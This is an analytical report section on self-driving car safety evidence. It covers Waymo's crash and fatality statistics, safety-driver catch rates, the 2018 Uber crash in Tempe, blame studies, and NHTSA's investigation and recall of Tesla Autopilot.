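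According to Quartz, analysts quoted by the *Los Angeles Times* point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Critics also want more evaluations by people who don't work with the company. But Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, says in a comment that Waymo published that the results are stronger because they are consistent across cities.

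Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes exclude them too. That is fair for comparing crash rates, but a driverless car could contribute to a death without affecting those rates, for example by making other vehicles swerve into each other or by delaying an ambulance.

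*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but because it doesn't use mileage, it can't show whether any of them crashes less often. Collisions at intersections and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of the total for driverless cars, as one would expect if the rates of those crashes had fallen the most. This agrees with the pattern in Waymo's results.

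### What freeway driving changes

Waymo has begun driving on freeways but has too few miles there for a comparison with human drivers, so its published advantage applies only to other roads. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occurred on interstates and freeways.

Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but the crashes happen at higher speeds. If Waymo pooled all its miles, adding freeway trips could lower its crash rate and make the average crash more dangerous, even if the software stayed the same. Waymo says it will report the two kinds of road separately once it has enough miles.

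Off the freeway, nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit, so it is unclear how much of Waymo's overall advantage would remain on faster roads, where more deaths would be expected.

### Why deaths are harder to measure than injuries

Deaths are so rare that an autonomous car can drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the rate of minor events can be measured in fewer miles because they happen more often. Its 6.1 million miles with trained operators in the cars were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the frequency of minor collisions, but far too few to measure the rate of deaths.

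The mileage needed can be calculated. Suppose a car causes deaths at an unknown rate λ per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of no deaths in N miles is then

e^(−λN)

The upper 95% confidence limit is the death rate per mile, λ, at which the chance of zero deaths in N miles would be 5%. Setting e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So after zero deaths in N miles, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/N.

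In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this to an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than the average driver. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the margin of error is about 1.96/√n, where n is the number of deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's streets, so less than a million miles without one would be enough to show that a car had no more of them than human drivers do.

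Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an average US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022 and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At those rates, between three and four people would have died over that distance.

The national average is a poor match for Waymo because it includes rural roads and freeways, and because it counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes. Teoh and colleagues provide a better comparison. They counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving on non-freeway roads in the cities where Waymo operated. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would have been involved in about six fatal crashes.

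### The fatal crashes, and who hit whom

Driverless Waymos have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a Waymo that had legally stopped in San Francisco. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal responsibility for robots, describes this as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside, and says Waymo was not at fault.

The other crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:30 a.m. on 14 September 2025. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Boing Boing (2025) said that the car was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away. Waymo reported to the government that this vehicle was a passenger car passing the Waymo on its left, and that the Waymo was empty and driving itself (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*).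 The motorcyclist died, and police began looking for the driver who had fled.

On these accounts, neither death resulted from a decision error by the Waymo. One car was standing still when a speeding driver hit it, and the other was right to stop for a pedestrian. The second crash, in Tempe, leaves a little more doubt, because the car could have braked too sharply for someone following it, and the account comes from Waymo. Investigators could check how hard the car braked using the detailed sensor recordings that Waymo has of its crashes.

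Being hit from behind is Waymo's most common kind of injury crash. Collisions between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another make up 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes. Waymo's rate for these collisions is only 48% below the human rate, compared with 96% below for collisions at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle collisions of this kind, another car hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another car twice. Human drivers were hit at a higher rate, but the difference could be due to chance. Human drivers can't always avoid being hit from behind, but the figures don't rule out that driverless cars sometimes stop when other drivers don't expect it.

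Other severe crashes began with a human driver. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in *ABC7 San Francisco's Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In *Fox 10 Phoenix's Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, the company says that a truck going over 80 mph on a 35 mph road hit a Waymo waiting at a traffic light and pushed it into another. One person suffered life-threatening injuries. Under Waymo's counting method, that crash would add two crashed vehicles to its record.

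Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo the likely or possible main contributor in 10 of its 64 police-reportable driverless crashes. Those 10 amount to one per five million miles, and none of the 64 was fatal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, is examining a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

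### What two fatal crashes say about the death rate

Waymo has had two fatal crashes where human drivers would have had about six, which is a good record but could be luck. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, it would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time and three or fewer about 15% of the time, so one more crash would weaken the evidence. This is consistent with Waymo's statement that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

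Waymo's cars may reduce deaths less than they reduce serious injuries. If both fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious ones, two thirds of its serious crashes killed someone, compared with roughly a tenth for human drivers. Three crashes are far too few to be sure, and the filter on serious injuries could explain part of the difference. But the difference could plausibly also have a physical cause, because the software can prevent most crashes that its own driving would cause, but the remaining crashes include some that other people cause at extreme speeds. It would therefore be unwise to apply the 95% figure to deaths, though forecasts that self-driving cars will nearly eliminate them tend to do so.

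Lee's claim concerns deaths from the car's own decision errors. None is known in Waymo's driverless miles, so the upper limit under the 3/N rule is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year. At the upper limit, a fleet doing all that driving would kill about 35,000 people a year through its errors, or 350,000 in a decade. The true figure could also be close to zero. Waymo's record is therefore compatible with a gross toll of hundreds of thousands of deaths, but is not evidence of one.

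### Faults that every car shares

The 3/N rule assumes that past miles are a fair guide to future ones. A software update can break this assumption because it changes every car that receives it. Waymo pools all its software versions when it calculates crash rates, saying that dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. The good record of older versions could therefore keep the pooled rate low for a while after a dangerous new version is released.

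Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. At that rate, a software version that killed ten times as many people per mile as the average American driver would cause about one death every two weeks, and someone would presumably notice the problem by the second or third death. A much larger fleet would reach the same number of deaths within hours, leaving little time to withdraw the software before many more people died.

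Some recalls have involved common faults, meaning defects shared by every car that runs the same software. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in May 2025 after minor collisions. It also cites a report that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, agreed to recall its software after a crash in Las Vegas. TechYes describes a federal investigation, opened in 2024, into Waymos that hit gates, chains and parked vehicles or appeared to disobey traffic signals. NHTSA was also investigating reports that the cars drove on the wrong side of the road.

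Waymo has also recalled its software because the cars drove past stopped school buses. This error usually hurts nobody, but it could kill a child who is crossing. A person in the driver's seat would have a good chance of catching it, since the bus and its lights are visible well in advance and the right response is to stop. Every car with the faulty software will repeat the mistake in the same situation, whereas one careless human driver endangers the children on one route. But a company can correct the error in all its cars with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers.

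### What remote staff can do

When a driverless Waymo meets a difficult or unusual situation, it can contact a person at a remote site, who gives it more information about its surroundings. Waymo calls this remote assistance. Teoh and colleagues distinguish it from remote operation, in which the remote person controls the vehicle directly, and they want the federal crash database to record the two separately.

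Remote assistants can help with problems that develop slowly, such as a confusing road closure, where the car can wait for an answer. But another driver may run into the car while it is stopped in the road. Waymo includes such collisions in its crash rates, so any that occur already reduce its measured advantage.

Remote staff can do almost nothing in the last seconds before a crash, because they have to receive the car's request, understand the scene and reply. In Tempe, the motorcyclist collided with the Waymo and then, less than a second later, with the other car. Bainbridge judged that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. That applies even more strongly to remote staff, because her operators were already watching the plant.

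Remote assistance is also limited because the car must detect that it needs help before it sends a request. If it classifies a school bus as an ordinary bus with high confidence, it is unlikely to send one. Remote assistance is therefore a poor defence against the errors that matter most for Lee's claim, those the machine makes without detecting any difficulty. A remote assistant can also give a wrong answer, which would add to h, the harm done by supervision.

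Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Its safety page does not give the number of requests or the proportion of wrong answers, so readers can't calculate a catch rate. The crash figures measure the car together with its remote staff, and the car might do worse without their help. The figures do show that a machine can have a low injury rate with no one watching the road from the driver's seat.

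### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A human driver also set off the crash that shut down the driverless programme of Cruise, Waymo's former rival in San Francisco. The driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

The dragging, unlike the initial collision, was a decision error. A car that has just hit someone should stay where it is until it is clear that nobody is underneath. A human driver would have had a good chance of realising this, because the collision was visible and the pedestrian had not reappeared. So a person in the driver's seat might have prevented the later injuries, even if no one could have reacted in time to prevent the first. Cruise's federal reports list a remote operator or assistant for its driverless crashes, but remote supervision did not prevent the dragging.

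It isn't clear how much worse Cruise's cars were overall. Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise the likely or possible main contributor in 9 of its 41 police-reportable driverless crashes, or 22%, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, the difference means little, and Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a full crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, based on about 750,000 driverless Cruise miles.

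Cruise's handling of the crash also exposed a weakness in the evidence about driverless cars. California suspended Cruise's driverless operations and, according to a headline in The Drive, said the company had lied about its footage of the crash. Cruise later settled with NHTSA over its failure to report the crash fully. Waymo's figures depend on the same system of company reporting. A company would struggle to conceal a death, because police and reporters would hear of it, but it could more easily leave out what its car did after the first impact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies don't have to disclose their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them.

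## Trained safety drivers in Arizona: Waymo's tests and the Uber crash

Before Waymo sent its cars out empty, it tested them with safety drivers, trained employees who sat at the wheel to take over when needed. Its tests around Phoenix in 2019 provide the most direct measurement of a catch rate on public roads. Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo examined 6.1 million miles of this driving in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* and estimated which collisions would have happened if the drivers had not intervened. By their count, the drivers prevented or softened 29 of 47 collisions, or 62%. A safety driver working for Uber failed to prevent a death in the same metropolitan area in March 2018.

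### How Waymo simulated the collisions that drivers prevented

The cars drove by day and night on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact with another road user or object, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

Waymo used counterfactual simulation, a computer reconstruction of what would have happened had the driver not intervened, to find the contacts that drivers had prevented. It analysed every time a driver switched off the automated mode, although only a tiny fraction of these takeovers involved safety. Each simulation began with the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at the moment of takeover. Waymo then ran the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software that the car had been using, and calculated where the car would have gone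 over the next few seconds.

It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. An overlap doesn't always mean a collision, because the others might have reacted. For example, a Waymo might slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, and its driver might see that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, take over and resume speed, so the car behind doesn't have to brake. If the simulated Waymo keeps slowing while the car behind moves as recorded, the two overlap. In reality, the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

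In such cases, Waymo replaced the recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions, based on data from real crashes and near-crashes. The model limits how quickly they react and how hard they can brake or swerve, with different versions for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. It produces a single response to each situation, although real drivers' responses vary. Waymo then estimated how severe any remaining collision would be from the speed and angle of impact and the type of object.

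More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the simulation. Since 29 did lead to contact, the drivers must have taken over more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average.

| Type of contact | Happened | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles meet at an angle, mostly while turning or crossing | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
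| Head-on, reversing, or a pedestrian or cyclist hitting the car | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The 62% figure is slightly too high. In two of the 29 simulated cases there was still contact despite the takeover, though the simulation showed a worse impact without it. One of the 18 other contacts involved a car with no driver aboard, during 65,000 driverless miles that Schwall and colleagues included. The drivers therefore prevented 27 of the 46 contacts they had a chance to prevent, or 59%. With so few contacts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 44% and 72%, even if every simulation was right.

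The rate also depends heavily on the type of collision. Drivers changed the outcome of 2 of the 16 rear-end collisions and 27 of the 31 others. In most of the rear-end collisions, another car ran into a Waymo that had stopped or slowed, and a safety driver can do little about that.

Nearly all of the contacts involved a mistake by somebody else, so the 62% is also not strictly a catch rate for the machine's errors. In one case, late at night, a driver came towards a Waymo on the wrong side of the road. The safety driver avoided the collision. In the simulation, the software braked to a stop before the other car hit the Waymo at 29 mph, and it is hard to call that response an error.

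In six cases the Waymo moved into another vehicle's path, twice while changing lanes and four times while turning right as someone tried to pass it on that side. These cases are the closest to decision errors, and the safety drivers prevented or softened the collision in all six. But six cases are so few that this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. The other drivers also shared the fault in some cases, including one who was going more than 30 mph over the speed limit.

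### Why the rate for minor contacts is not a rate for deaths

None of the 47 contacts killed anyone, and Waymo did not expect any of the simulated ones to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. It expected no injuries from 30 of the 47. The other 17 had at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury or worse, and eight of those were violent enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about 0.08 deaths over the same distance, so the tests were too short to measure what share of fatal errors safety drivers catch.

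Fatal crashes also differ in type. On urban roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, rear-end collisions make up 34% of the crashes that police record but only 5% of fatal ones. In about 60% of the fatal crashes, a single vehicle leaves the road, hits a fixed object, rolls over, or strikes a pedestrian or cyclist. The Waymos had no such crashes, real or simulated. This is evidence in the software's favor, but it also means the data can't be used to estimate how often a safety driver would prevent such a crash.

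The drivers prevented or softened 13 of the 17 contacts that might have injured someone, compared with 16 of the 30 harmless ones, many of which were gentle bumps from behind. The catch rate for deaths could therefore be higher than 62%, but it could also be much lower if the deadliest errors leave the driver the least time to react.

Waymo also chose drivers with good records, taught them defensive driving and how to recognise fatigue, restricted their phone use and continually monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect such drivers to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers do, because they have nothing else to attend to. The laboratory studies of vigilance give some reason to doubt this, and Waymo did not test it against a control group. Owners of ordinary cars with driver assistance do not get this training or monitoring.

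Schwall and colleagues caution that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, because the other person might have behaved differently from the model. The simulations may also have missed some collisions, because a driver who braked in the simulation might in reality have been distracted. They modelled only the first impact, though they say that in about 95% of fatal collisions between vehicles on such roads there is no second impact or it is no worse than the first. The behaviour models belong to Waymo, so outsiders cannot easily rerun the calculations.

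The study also doesn't estimate h, the harm that supervision causes, or count the collisions that drivers caused and the software would have avoided. In one case from Uber's records, a safety driver took over, steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Without a simulation, it's impossible to tell whether the driver caused a needless collision or prevented a head-on one.

The result is out of date as a measure of Waymo's present system. Schwall and colleagues deliberately used the 2019 software, because Waymo had used the events they were simulating to improve later versions. Waymo's cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles with no one at the wheel. The 62% is still a useful measure of what attentive, well-managed safety drivers can do with early software, mostly in minor collisions.

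### How the Uber car failed to brake for Elaine Herzberg

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with a safety driver at the wheel. The timeline below is from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

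| Seconds before impact | Speed, mph | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
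| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It predicted an object's path by combining its past positions with a typical goal for that type of object. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. The software therefore treated Herzberg's steady walk across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted that none of them would enter the car's lane.

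Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, so the IIHS was too generous when it wrote that the car eventually identified her. The safety drivers had practised with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and they told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The human supervisor was therefore prepared for the case that the machine could not handle, and Lee's claim depends on this kind of complementary strength.

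When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's rules for emergencies prevented it from braking hard. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Whenever avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking than a set limit, the software waited one second to check the hazard and let the driver take over. It did not warn the driver when this second began. After that second, it braked as hard as the limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

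The NTSB found no mechanical defect in the car and no sensor failure during the trip, so this was a decision error. A simpler automatic system might have corrected it. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, with no help from the driver. The real system might have done worse, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection was supposed to work.

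Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's past positions when its classification changed and allowed for jaywalking. The software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber was testing its own work, but the result suggests that six months of engineering could remove an error the company had relied on people to catch.

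### How long a watching driver would have had

Nothing blocked the driver's view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds. The car's video is misleading because she appears in it only about two seconds before impact. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said it would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving. But NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and could see considerably further than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer knew what to look for, so 637 feet is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary driver.

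Even 5.6 seconds would have been enough for a watching driver to stop the car, which was then about 350 feet from Herzberg. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled 98 feet before braking. Police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it within another 72 feet. The driver could therefore have waited almost three seconds longer and still stopped short of her. Gentler braking might also have given Herzberg time to walk clear.

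The safety driver was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. Records from the video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's route, but its records show no interaction at that time.

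The safety driver therefore failed to notice Herzberg in time. There is no evidence that she saw Herzberg earlier and misjudged the danger. She reacted within about a second of looking up, but by then it was too late to prevent the crash. The alert also came too late, sounding 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less time than a person needs to react.

The safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in total. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it usually works.

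Uber had already caught other drivers breaking its rule against using a phone, so replacing this driver with a more conscientious one would probably not have solved the problem. The crash can still be seen as simple misconduct, because she broke a clear rule and put the phone in place before the car's performance that evening had given her any reason to trust it.

### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

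When the driver began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. That September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made recording easier, and having one person in each car let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise used two people.

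Uber said the second person had been there to collect data, not for safety, but some employees warned managers that a driver alone would find it harder to stay alert. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person gave the driver more to do and took away a safeguard. A second person working on a laptop would have missed some hazards, but would surely have noticed the driver watching television.

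A camera pointed at the driver throughout each trip, but Uber rarely looked at the recordings. Managers told investigators that they made random checks, but they couldn't document how often, and they said most checks followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone, and it checked so few recordings that others may have broken the rule without being caught.

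Investigators found no evidence that, before the Tempe crash, anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The company had no separate safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of protection against their complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again,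 monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

One death is not enough to establish a catch rate for Uber's drivers, so it can't be fairly compared with Waymo's 62%. But the companies managed their drivers very differently. Waymo says it monitored its drivers continually, while Uber mostly reviewed recordings after someone complained. People who supervise machines may need to be supervised themselves, which would add to the cost.

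### Who gets the blame when both fail

The local prosecutor withdrew from the case because of earlier work with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019, the prosecutor of another Arizona county found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors later charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

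Experiments from the year before the crash suggest that the public would tend to divide the blame similarly. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans recruited online to read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because participants answered both questions similarly.

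In one study with 786 participants, a story described a machine driving towards a pedestrian while the person supervising it failed to intervene, much as in Tempe. The machine received an average rating of 57 and the person 73. When a second machine supervised instead, the main machine's rating rose to 68, though it had behaved identically. Another study, with 779 participants, compared a car supervised by a human with a fully autonomous one. The car or its manufacturer received a rating of 76 when no human was responsible for supervising and 60 when one was.

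People and machines received about the same blame when only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the first would have avoided, so participants were not generally reluctant to blame machines. They also did not think the machines were less competent. In a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the difference in blame between people and machines disappeared, so the result may not extend to every kind of accident.

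Awad and colleagues worry that when both the car and its supervisor have failed, juries will be too lenient with manufacturers, and manufacturers will then have less reason to improve their cars. They suggest national safety rules may be needed instead. If they are right, putting a person in the car could keep the error rate e higher than it would otherwise be. The Tempe case fits their prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a driver streaming television is more obviously at fault than the supervisors in the stories, and criminal law generally makes it easier to convict a person than a company.

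The ratings also suggest that supervisors may be too slow to intervene. In the first study, a human supervisor who wrongly overrode the machine and killed someone received a rating of 87, compared with 73 for one who failed to correct the machine's fatal mistake. The second study found a similar gap. A supervisor who wants to avoid blame therefore has some reason not to intervene when in doubt, which would reduce harmful overrides but also let more of the machine's mistakes through. Nobody in these studies had to decide in a moving car, so they don't show whether drivers actually behave this way.

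## Tesla's driver assistance and the owners who supervise it

Waymo and Uber paid and trained people to watch their test cars, but Tesla relies on its customers to do this, who have no such training and are usually just trying to get somewhere. By October 2025, NHTSA estimated about 2.9 million Teslas were equipped with Full Self-Driving, the more capable of the company's two systems. This makes Tesla the largest case of ordinary people supervising a machine on the road.

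### What Autopilot and Full Self-Driving do

Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which uses lane markings to keep the car centred. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, follows a route, and responds to traffic lights and stop signs. Both are partial automation, or Level 2. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver is on the loop and must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

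A Level 2 system isn't supposed to handle every hazard, so Tesla can argue that a car that fails to brake for a parked fire engine is operating within its specification. The failure is still a decision error under this report's definition.

Jacobs reports in *Tesla is making drivers pay monthly for features the car already has* that Tesla no longer includes Autopilot with new cars in the United States and Canada. Buyers get only the cruise control and must subscribe to FSD for $99 a month if they want automatic steering. Some drivers who would have used a fairly simple system, mostly on highways, will therefore supervise a more complicated one that also drives through junctions.

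The names of the systems have been disputed for years. According to Jacobs, a California judge found that Tesla's marketing had deceptively overstated what both systems could do. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now calls FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany objected to the old name. Tesla says in its defence that it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

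### The 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating why Teslas on Autopilot were hitting emergency vehicles. It expanded the investigation in 2022 as EA22-002 and closed it in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators examined 446 in detail, using video and data from the cars where they could. For the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions.

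| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
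| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. These deaths fit Lee's claim best, because the machine failed to respond to something in its path while a person was sitting at the controls. In July 2023, for example, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across the road. NHTSA inspected the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

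For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A driver at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, at 0.8 g, can stop for a stationary object if he first sees it about 3.5 seconds away. An attentive driver could therefore probably have avoided at least the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or more, and could have made many of the others less severe.

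Most drivers did little or nothing to avoid the crash. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% didn't steer or steered equally late. Fortune (2022) reported an earlier NHTSA finding that drivers in many crashes had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but still took no action. Where video was available, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average, too late to serve as a warning.

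The 82% is a share of the crashes NHTSA collected, so it can't show what share of Autopilot's errors owners catch. When an owner brakes in time for a fire engine, there is usually nothing to report. The 211 crashes would imply about 21,000 dangerous errors if owners caught 99% of them, but about 420 if owners caught half. Waymo's simulations of its safety drivers avoided this problem because Waymo recorded the successful takeovers too.

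The investigation shows that drivers failed to prevent deaths they had time to prevent. It also suggests that they failed mainly because they did not notice the danger. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, although they had met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time.

### Crashes that began with the driver's own steering

In 111 crashes, the driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident. These crashes belong in h, the harm that supervision itself causes. Autopilot resisted when the driver tried to adjust the steering. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Investigators examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override.

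Nobody died in these crashes, according to NHTSA's table, but they show how an override can be harmful even when the driver never decided to overrule the machine. NHTSA also tested other companies' systems, which paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that people could use almost anywhere.

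### The recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its American cars with Autopilot. It said the system's controls might not be enough to stop drivers misusing it, and sent the remedy as a software update. Teslarati quotes a description of the changes, which included more checks when a driver switched on Autosteer or used it away from controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

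NHTSA doubted that the update was enough. It opened an inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the original investigation, because of 20 crashes of updated cars and its own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates, outside the recall, that seemed to address the same problems.

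In one test, NHTSA covered the driver-facing camera and compared cars before and after the update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency found no difference in when the warnings began. With the camera covered, a car has to rely on other signs of attention, mainly force on the steering wheel. Owners had been defeating that check for years. In older Teslas, an orange jammed into the wheel could supply enough force, according to InsideEVs.

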